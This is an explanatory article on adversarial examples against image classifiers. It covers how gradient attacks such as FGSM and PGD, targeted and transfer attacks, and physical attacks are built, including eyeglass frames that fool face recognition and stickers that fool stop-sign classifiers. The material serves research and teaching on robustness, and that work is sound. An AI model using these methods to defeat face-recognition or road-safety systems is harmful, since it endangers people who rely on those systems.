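# Adversarial examples: images that machine classifiers get wrong, and how they differ from deepfakes and nonsense images

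## How does an image classifier turn pixels into a label?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a trained classifier gets wrong even though a person can plainly see what it shows. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck". It learns to do this from labelled examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Adversarial examples are often confused with deepfakes and nonsense images. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos that someone has made or altered with a generative model, and they mislead people. Nonsense images are patterns that a classifier labels with high confidence, although people cannot recognise anything in them.

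### Pixels and scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. In most files these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs long used in research, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that one version of the collection stores each image as a number for the label, followed by 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue, each set row by row. Mathematicians call a list of 3,072 numbers a vector and treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Programs usually divide the pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

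The classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter one, with one score per label. In the CIFAR-10 example from Krishna's (2025) University of Washington lecture, the function takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten. The simplest function of this kind computes each score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. Each label has its own weights and constant, so the function has 30,730 adjustable numbers for CIFAR-10.

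The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses a simple example with a four-pixel grey image and three possible labels: cat, chicken and dog. Suppose the pixels have the values 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5. The weights in the table below are made up to give the textbook's scores.

| Label | Weights on the four pixels | Constant | Score | Exponential of score | Confidence |
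|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.4, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| chicken | 1.0, 1.0, −2.0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| dog | −0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The score for chicken is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2. This is the highest of the three scores, so the classifier labels the image "chicken".

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label through a series of many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the scores. Using many layers allows far more complicated boundaries between labels than a single weighted sum can produce, but the network is still a fixed function from pixel values to scores.

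### From scores to confidence

Scores can be negative or larger than 1, so they are awkward to read as probabilities. A formula called softmax converts them by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then dividing each result by their total. In the toy case the total is 13.09, and 9.03 / 13.09 gives the 0.69 for chicken. A classifier's confidence is the figure it gives to its chosen label.

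The three figures in the last column must add up to 1, because softmax divides them all by their total. If one confidence goes down, the others go up. The classifier's output therefore can't show that none of the labels fits, unless the designers have added a label for that. In CIFAR-10, for example, the "automobile" label covers sedans and SUVs, the "truck" label covers only big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that neither includes pickup trucks. Given a photograph of a pickup, a classifier with CIFAR-10's ten labels will still divide a total confidence of 1 among them.

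Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the table leaves the confidences at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, although every score is now far below zero. A confidence of 0.69 therefore reflects how far the score for chicken is above the scores for cat and dog, not how closely the image resembles a chicken. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that a network would rate as typical of a label. They searched for a high raw score instead of a high confidence, because confidence can also rise when the scores of the other labels fall.

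A confidence of 0.69 does not necessarily mean a 69 percent chance of being right. Doubling all the scores in the table leaves the ranking and the answer unchanged, but raises the confidence in chicken from 0.69 to 0.90. Training can have a similar effect. Once a simple classifier gets every training image right, larger weights still improve its result on the measure that training uses, and they push the confidences towards 0 and 1 without changing any answers. Dive into Deep Learning points out that people have to check on real images whether confidence matches accuracy. A match on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee a match on inputs that don't look like anything.

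### Training, and the gradient

Training finds the weights using a measure of error called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence that the classifier gives to the right label. If the toy image is a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it is a dog, the classifier gave the right label a confidence of only 0.10, and the loss is about 2.30. A confident wrong answer has a large loss because the loss grows without limit as the confidence in the right label approaches zero.

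Training uses the loss instead of the number of wrong answers because the loss changes smoothly. A tiny change in a weight makes the loss slightly better or worse, which shows which way to move the weight. The number of wrong answers can't be used this way because such a small change almost never affects it.

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of images, many thousands of times. With softmax and this loss, the gradient calculation starts from the confidences minus the right answer. For a chicken image, the right answer is 0 for cat, 1 for chicken and 0 for dog, so the differences are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. The chicken score should go up and the other two should go down, in those proportions.

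The change to each weight is found by multiplying the difference for its score by the pixel value the weight applies to, then by the step size. The second pixel has the value 1.0, so with a step size of 0.1 the chicken weight on that pixel goes from 1.0 to 1.031 and the cat weight goes from 0.2 to 0.179. The third pixel is 0, so its weights do not change. A network with many layers needs a longer calculation, which an algorithm called backpropagation does efficiently by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time.

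Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, because the loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. In the toy example's table, the third pixel has a weight of −2.0 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, so brightening it lowers the chicken score and raises the other two. Increasing its brightness from 0 to 0.1 changes the scores to 2.0 for chicken, 1.1 for cat and 0.35 for dog. The confidence in chicken drops from 0.69 to 0.63, and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47.

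Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient with respect to the pixels to study a network trained on 1.2 million photographs with 1,000 labels. Close to any given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient supplies the weights. Its largest entries mark the pixels that Simonyan and colleagues describe as needing the least change to affect the score the most. They used the gradient to map where the object was in a picture, which took only one backward pass through the network. The gradient can also help someone change the classifier's answer, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed it by backpropagation for that purpose in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

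### Testing on held-out images

A classifier with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training images perfectly, even if their labels are random. Good results on those images are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything general, so researchers normally hold some images back for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per label. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. An early neural network on Krizhevsky's page had a clean accuracy of 82 percent, or 89 percent when its training also included altered copies of the training images.

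These figures estimate how often the classifier will be right on new images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is small, roughly a third of a percentage point at 89 percent. The estimate assumes that the new images come from the same source as the training and test images, and that each is picked independently of the others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that if the source changes between training and use, we can't conclude anything about accuracy without a further assumption. The test images must also stay out of the design process, but researchers reuse the same test sets for years and pick the models that do well on them.

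An image stored as 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, is one of so many possible images that their number has about 7,400 digits. Almost all of them look like static. The test set is a random sample from the tiny fraction that are photographs of ten kinds of object. High clean accuracy means that errors are rare among images picked that way, but it doesn't measure how close any of those images is to the nearest error. It also doesn't cover images that someone has searched for because the classifier gets them wrong, since those aren't picked at random.

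### How far apart are two images?

Identifying the nearest error requires a measure of distance, and two are common. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The toy image has values 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5. If all four change by 0.1, to 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, the largest change is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is the square root of 4 × 0.01, or 0.2. If only the second value changes, from 1.0 to 0.8, the Euclidean distance is still 0.2, but the largest change rises to 0.2. A limit on the largest change therefore allows small changes to every value but no large change to any of them, while a limit on Euclidean distance allows a larger change to one value if the others change less.

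Experiments often limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may move up or down by at most 8 steps. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.031, or 3 percent. The smallest change such a file can record is one step, or 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to smaller changes, since the file discards them.

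Both measures approximate how different two images look to a person, but neither does it very well. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, and changing only one pixel from black to white gives about 1.73, though the first is a faint change across the whole picture and the second is a white dot. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce large distances on both measures, though few people would notice the shift.

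Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance metric perfectly captures human judgments of similarity, and they use these measures because earlier work did. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaced the formula with people in the search for adversarial examples. The images people picked as most similar could differ from those ranked highest by a sum of the pixel changes. The formulas are still used mostly because a computer can evaluate them quickly and take their gradients, whereas asking people is slow and gives no gradient. Their weakness matters less when the limit on changes is very small, because hardly anyone will see a difference if no pixel value moves by more than a step or two.

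### The classifier's answer and the person's

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Nothing in that arithmetic shows whether the label is right, so calling it a mistake requires an outside standard, such as what a person sees in the same image.

Carlini and Wagner write C(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to an image x and C\*(x) for the correct label. The network computes C, but they give no formula for C\*, which in practice comes from people. The labels in a collection like CIFAR-10 record what people take the pictures to show, and when somebody alters a picture slightly, researchers keep the old label on the grounds that a person would still give the same answer. Goodfellow and colleagues change images of handwritten digits by as much as a quarter of the brightness range, and argue that it is fair to expect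 a classifier to read them because people still can without difficulty.

The standard works best where people agree and their answer is on the list of labels. It is weaker for a blurry photograph that might show a shirt or a T-shirt, and it gives no usable label for a pickup truck, which anyone can name but CIFAR-10 leaves out. It is the wrong standard for some tasks, such as sorting pictures into "authentic" and "generated", because the right answer depends on where the picture came from, and a person looking at it may well get that wrong.

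## What is an adversarial example, and how is one made?

Spammers looked for inputs that classifiers get wrong years before anyone tried this with photographs. Researchers working on spam and malware had developed much of the method before it was applied to deep networks.

### Spam, malware and ostriches

A simple spam filter computes a weighted sum, as the toy classifier does, but uses word counts instead of pixels. Words that are common in spam raise a message's score, words that are common in ordinary mail lower it, and the filter blocks any message whose score is too high. To lower the score, a spammer can misspell words that raise it or add words that lower it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on such evasion to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past a linear filter and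 leave it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures. When filters were extended to extract text from pictures, spammers covered the text with noise patterns that made it unreadable to the software but not to people.

Early attacks of this kind worked mostly on linear filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a method for any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks. The attacker starts from a malicious file, computes the gradient of the "malicious" score with respect to the input, takes a small step that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step takes the input beyond a fixed distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to that distance. Biggio and colleagues kept going after the score had crossed the classifier's threshold,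 because a defender could shift the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed it.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on a detector that counted keywords in the structure of PDF files. They allowed only additions, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one without breaking the file is hard. A linear classifier missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 keywords were added. Neural networks were harder to fool at first. Their scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was near zero and didn't show which changes would help. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones solved this problem. Biggio and colleagues also made a classifier of handwritten digits label a "3" as a "7", although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

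Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for altered images of this sort. They took a photograph that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Write x for the original image, δ for the change (the perturbation), C for the classifier and t for the chosen wrong label. The problem is then:

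minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label gives no gradient to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the label t and minimised a sum:

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text (2019)*, the first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second pushes it towards the chosen label. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, and if c is too small, the image gets the new label but changes more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried different values of c, solving the problem each time with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. The method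 only approximates the smallest change, because a neural network's loss has many low points and the algorithm may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

One of their targets was AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They printed a set of randomly chosen photographs beside altered copies that look the same, and AlexNet labelled every copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a network which does well on new photographs would also do well on tiny variations of photographs it already gets right.

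### The small-change definition, and robust accuracy

Most experiments since then fix a limit on the change in advance. Let y be the correct label of an image x, and suppose that the classifier gets it right, so C(x) = y. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. An adversarial example is then any image x + δ for which:

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. The definition works with any measure of distance, but the usual choice is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any one pixel value.

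*DeepFool (2015)* instead defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, with no preset limit on its size. The average size of that change over many images measures how stable the classifier is. Because the definition compares the new answer with the classifier's previous answer rather than the correct one, the smallest change to an image that the classifier already gets wrong may correct the error.

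With a budget, one can define robust accuracy, the share of test images that keep their correct label under every permitted change. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if no permitted change produces an error. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

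Nobody can compute robust accuracy by trying every permitted change. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images can have 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and an attack fools it on 50 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is then at most 40 percent. If a better attack fools it on 5 more, it is at most 35 percent. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so published figures tend to be too high, sometimes by a lot. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that turned out weaker under later attacks than their inventors had reported.

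### The definition by intent

Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had also defined the term by the attacker's intent. Under this definition, the size of the change doesn't matter, and there need not be an original image. For example, a picture of spam text drawn from scratch to get past a filter would qualify.

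Researchers settled on the small-change rule because it makes the right answer known in advance. If ε is small enough, every permitted image keeps the original's label, so a program can make and score thousands of altered images without human help. With larger changes, a person would have to check each image. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, the small-change problem in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy was intended as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that its solution would also solve harder problems. By 2018 that had not happened. The best defences were networks trained directly against small changes, and they did poorly against other kinds of change.

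The rule leaves out most of what real attackers do. Somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs the copyright filter to miss it and viewers to enjoy it. Viewers will put up with cropping or an extra border, and some pirates film a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling case.

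They also tested the strongest defence for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had yet broken within its budget of 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the defended network got every digit wrong. Drawing a single line across a digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of 6 tries to find one. People could still read the digits. This wasn't a fair test of the defence's own claim, which covered only small changes. But it shows that a good score on small changes implies little about how well a defence will hold up against an attacker who isn't limited to them.

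A middle definition puts no limit on the change but requires a right answer that people can see. The digit with a line through it then counts as an adversarial example, and so may a printed object or an unaltered photograph chosen because a classifier gets it wrong. Patterns in which people see nothing don't count, although they can satisfy the definition based on intent. The small-change rule is a special case of the middle definition, and the methods below were all built for that rule.

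### Why small changes add up

Suppose a weighted-sum classifier sorts images the size of CIFAR-10's, with 3,072 pixel values each, into two classes. It computes a single score and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255.

The score is w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values and b is the constant. Changing the image from x to x + δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score as far as the budget allows, we reduce every pixel value that has a positive weight by the full 8/255 and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96.

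If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of them cancel. The sum of n random steps of equal size is typically about √n times a single step, and √3,072 is about 55, so the score moves by about 0.017, up or down. The random changes would lower it by 0.96 only if nearly all the tosses gave the direction that lowers the score.

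Suppose a photograph of a cat has a score of 0.5, which softmax turns into a confidence of 0.62. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.46, and the classifier labels the image "dog" with a confidence of 0.61. The random change typically leaves the score between 0.48 and 0.52, so the label is still "cat", with a confidence between 0.618 and 0.626. The two altered images are equally far from the original, whether distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel or by Euclidean distance. A photograph with a score of 2 would still be labelled "cat" after either change, so the aligned attack doesn't always succeed even in this example.

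In the general formula given by Goodfellow and colleagues, the aligned change shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of their weights. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. If the weights are equal in size, the aligned change is √n times as effective as a typical random one: twice as effective for four pixels, 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 390 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues believe this is the main reason adversarial examples exist, but there are competing explanations.

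Real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and half the digits still got the right label. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. Changes designed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, made that network misread every digit. Random noise of that smaller size raised the error rates of three networks only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.1 percent on unaltered test digits to 2.2 to 2.6 percent on noisy ones. This weak effect is probably why nobody discovered the problem by accident, even though dust, compression and sensor noise alter photographs all the time.

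### The fast gradient sign method

The same reasoning carries over to deep networks, since close to any one image they behave much like a weighted sum. Let J(x, y) be the loss for the image x with the correct label y, and let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

The attacker wants the loss to be as high as possible, so the problem is the same as in the cat-and-dog example with g in place of w. The answer is also the same. Move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

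x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓJ is another notation for the gradient g, and sign turns each entry into 1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues needs many. The method ignores the size of each gradient entry because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing an unimportant pixel by less than the limit gains nothing. If the limit were on Euclidean distance instead, the best step would change each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry.

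In the toy classifier with four pixels and three labels, the image has pixel values of 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5, and its correct label is "chicken". The gradient of the loss is −0.29, −0.22, 0.88 and 0.02 for the four pixels. With ε at 0.1, the method darkens the first two pixels and brightens the last two, which gives 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The confidence in "chicken" falls from 0.69 to 0.59, and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.54. The straight-line estimate of the new loss was 0.51, which is slightly low because the true loss curves upwards. The classifier still answers "chicken". Because small changes to only four pixels add up to little, the answer changes to "cat" only when ε passes 0.26, about a quarter of the brightness range.

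Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which they gave to GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. After one step of the method, the network labelled the panda a gibbon. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Most of the measurements allowed larger changes to each pixel. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9 percent of the altered images wrong. A deeper network, of a type called maxout, got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, a maxout network got 87 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6 percent in its wrong labels. For a linear classifier with two labels, the straight-line estimate gives exactly the worst permitted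 change. The attack raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance allowed. In a deep network the gradient may be quite different by the time the image gets there. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

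1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value that has gone more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

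The fourth step is the projection. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, the budget is 8 and each update changes the pixel by 3. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel goes to 123, then 126, then 129, and the projection puts it back to 128. If the sign then reverses because other pixels have changed, the pixel goes down to 125. A pixel that starts at 252 can never go above 255, the maximum in an ordinary image file, whatever the budget. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading here, since the attacker increases the loss.

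*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack (2022)* describes the method as a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. It also broadly resembles the procedure that Biggio and colleagues used on PDF files, which moved the input along a gradient and returned it to the limit whenever it went too far. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks (2017)* makes the search for the worst permitted change part of training a network. The inner half of the training problem searches for that change, and the outer half adjusts the network's weights to resist it.

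Wang and colleagues measured how much the extra steps help. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used deep network, on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. A single full step succeeded on 49.2 percent of the photographs, while ten steps of 1.6/255, starting from the original image, succeeded on 99.6 percent. At least half of the photographs therefore had an adversarial example within that budget that the single step missed. Even with more steps, the search can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss the worst change, so careful testers repeat it from several random starting points.

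### Targeted attacks

The attacks on the toy image and on ResNet-50 were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer would do. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, as the ostrich experiment did. The attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label t instead of raising the loss for the correct one, so the step becomes:

x′ = x − α · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The rest of projected gradient descent stays the same. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one with the same budget, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and it can be much harder. The toy classifier switches from "chicken" to "cat" at a budget of 0.26, but no attack can make it output "dog", because no setting of its four pixels gives dog the highest score. Deep networks with millions of parameters seem easier to push toward a chosen label. Papernot and colleagues reached their chosen label 97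 percent of the time while altering about 4 percent of the input values in each image. They limited how many values changed, but not how much each one changed.

Terms for this vary. Biggio and Roli call the errors "specific" or "generic" because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service.

### What the attacker can see

Both gradient methods assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can run backpropagation through it. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send in images and look at the output.

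How much this hinders the attack depends on what the model returns. If it returns scores, an attacker can brighten one pixel slightly and see how the scores change, which measures one entry of the gradient. Measuring the whole gradient this way takes 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, plus one for the unaltered image, and the attacker has to repeat the process after every step. Practical score-based attacks are designed to need fewer queries. If the model returns only a label, most small changes to the image don't change the output. An attacker can instead start with an image that already gets a wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, keeping each move that leaves the label wrong.

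Biggio and Roli point out that every attacker knows something about their target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures its makers trained it on.

White-box access includes everything that a black-box attacker has, so it can't make an attacker weaker. Gilmer and colleagues use this as a check on published results. If a model appears to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the white-box attack probably got stuck, which would mean the model's robust accuracy is lower than measured.

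### Transfer

An attacker can also target a model without querying it first. The attacker trains or downloads another model for the same task, called a surrogate, makes adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and tries them on the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to work on another. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files each, using the target's own answers as labels. Without the pull towards harmless files, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did with full knowledge of the target.

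Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training data. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and made adversarial examples on a network trained on one half. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half, got 26.2 percent of these wrong. A network of the same shape, trained on the other half, got 5.9 percent wrong, not far above the 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3 percent. An attack that depends on transfer evidently needs larger changes than one aimed at a model whose internals the attacker can see, but changes in the same direction can still fool a network that shares no training images with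 the original.

The 2026 review gives results for newer networks. Wang and colleagues made untargeted examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on other models, again with a budget of 16/255, twice the common limit of 8/255. VGG-16, like ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare them. The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong.

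| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 53.5 |

Ten plain steps fool ResNet-50 itself on nearly every image but transfer to other models less well than a single step does. The extra steps seem to exploit details peculiar to ResNet-50. The two refinements in the table counteract this by making the direction of each step less dependent on such details. Momentum adds part of the previous steps' gradients to each new one, and variance tuning also uses the gradients at nearby images. A method that Wang and colleagues list as GRA did better still, at 84.6 percent on VGG-16, 46.3 percent on ViT and 70.9 percent on Swin.

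Some of this progress is doubtful. When Wang and colleagues ran the published methods under identical conditions, some did no better than older baselines, and they suspect that the original comparisons were unfair. Success rates from separate papers are therefore hard to compare. Targeted examples also took far more computation in their tests, which used 300 steps for targeted examples and 10 for untargeted ones. Even so, the stronger untargeted methods succeed on a large share of images against networks of quite different design, so keeping a commercial model's parameters secret only partly protects it.

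## Can printed objects and unaltered photographs be adversarial examples too?

In the image attacks described so far, the attacker sets the pixel values in a file and gives that file to the classifier. A face scanner or a car takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the camera and can't control the camera's position or the light. Very small changes may be lost, because printers reproduce colours inexactly and a camera sensor may not pick up a difference of one or two brightness steps. Physical attacks therefore tend to use changes that people can see. These break the small-change rule, but they satisfy the middle definition as long as people still identify the object correctly.

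### Glasses that change a face's label

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. They trained two networks by adding new layers to an existing one. One network could recognise 10 people and the other 143, including three of the researchers, and their accuracy on held-out photographs was 97.43 and 96.75 percent, respectively. The researchers had white-box access to the networks, but they altered only the part of the picture that the frames cover and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

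The three researchers wore the frames themselves. When they tried to be misidentified as anyone else, they succeeded at least 80 percent of the time. Their success varied far more when they tried to pass as a specific person. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87 percent of the time and a woman passed as a particular man 88 percent of the time, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13 percent of the time.

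Heavy make-up can also defeat face recognition, but it attracts attention. Glasses look ordinary, and the wearer can plausibly blame any error on the software. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) later reported frames that were less conspicuous and worked more robustly.

### One pattern for many views

A pattern that works in one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by making the changing view part of the search. They call the method Expectation Over Transformation. Let x be the original colours of an object, x′ the altered colours, and t one way of seeing it, such as a particular distance, angle and lighting. The attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the x′ that maximises:

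average over t of [ log P(chosen label | t(x′)) − λ · distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

P is the classifier's confidence in the chosen label for that view. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random batch, averages the gradients and adjusts x′ slightly.

The logarithm favours patterns that fool the classifier from every view. Suppose there are only two views, front and side. One pattern gives the chosen label a confidence of 0.99 from the front and 0.05 from the side, and another gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Their average logarithms are −1.50 and −0.43, so the search selects the second pattern, which fools the classifier from both views.

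Athalye and colleagues used this to colour a 3D-printed turtle. For any fixed pose, each pixel in a computer rendering of the turtle is a weighted sum of its surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient can pass back from the picture to the surface. They also simulated camera noise, changes in lighting and the printer's colour errors. They had white-box access to their target, InceptionV3, a network that labels 78 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

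Athalye and colleagues drew the wrong labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for a printed baseball. Then they photographed each object 100 times from many positions. InceptionV3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it some other wrong label in 31 and got it right in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the colouring was responsible for the errors. They also found that fooling the classifier from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

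### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same averaging to a real stop sign. They photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added computed variations in brightness and cropping. They contrast this with the tests of the glasses, where pose, distance and lighting hardly varied.

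To decide where to put the stickers, they first ran the attack on the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The result showed which regions mattered most to the classifier. They then ran the attack again on only those regions, and shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs and ignoring.

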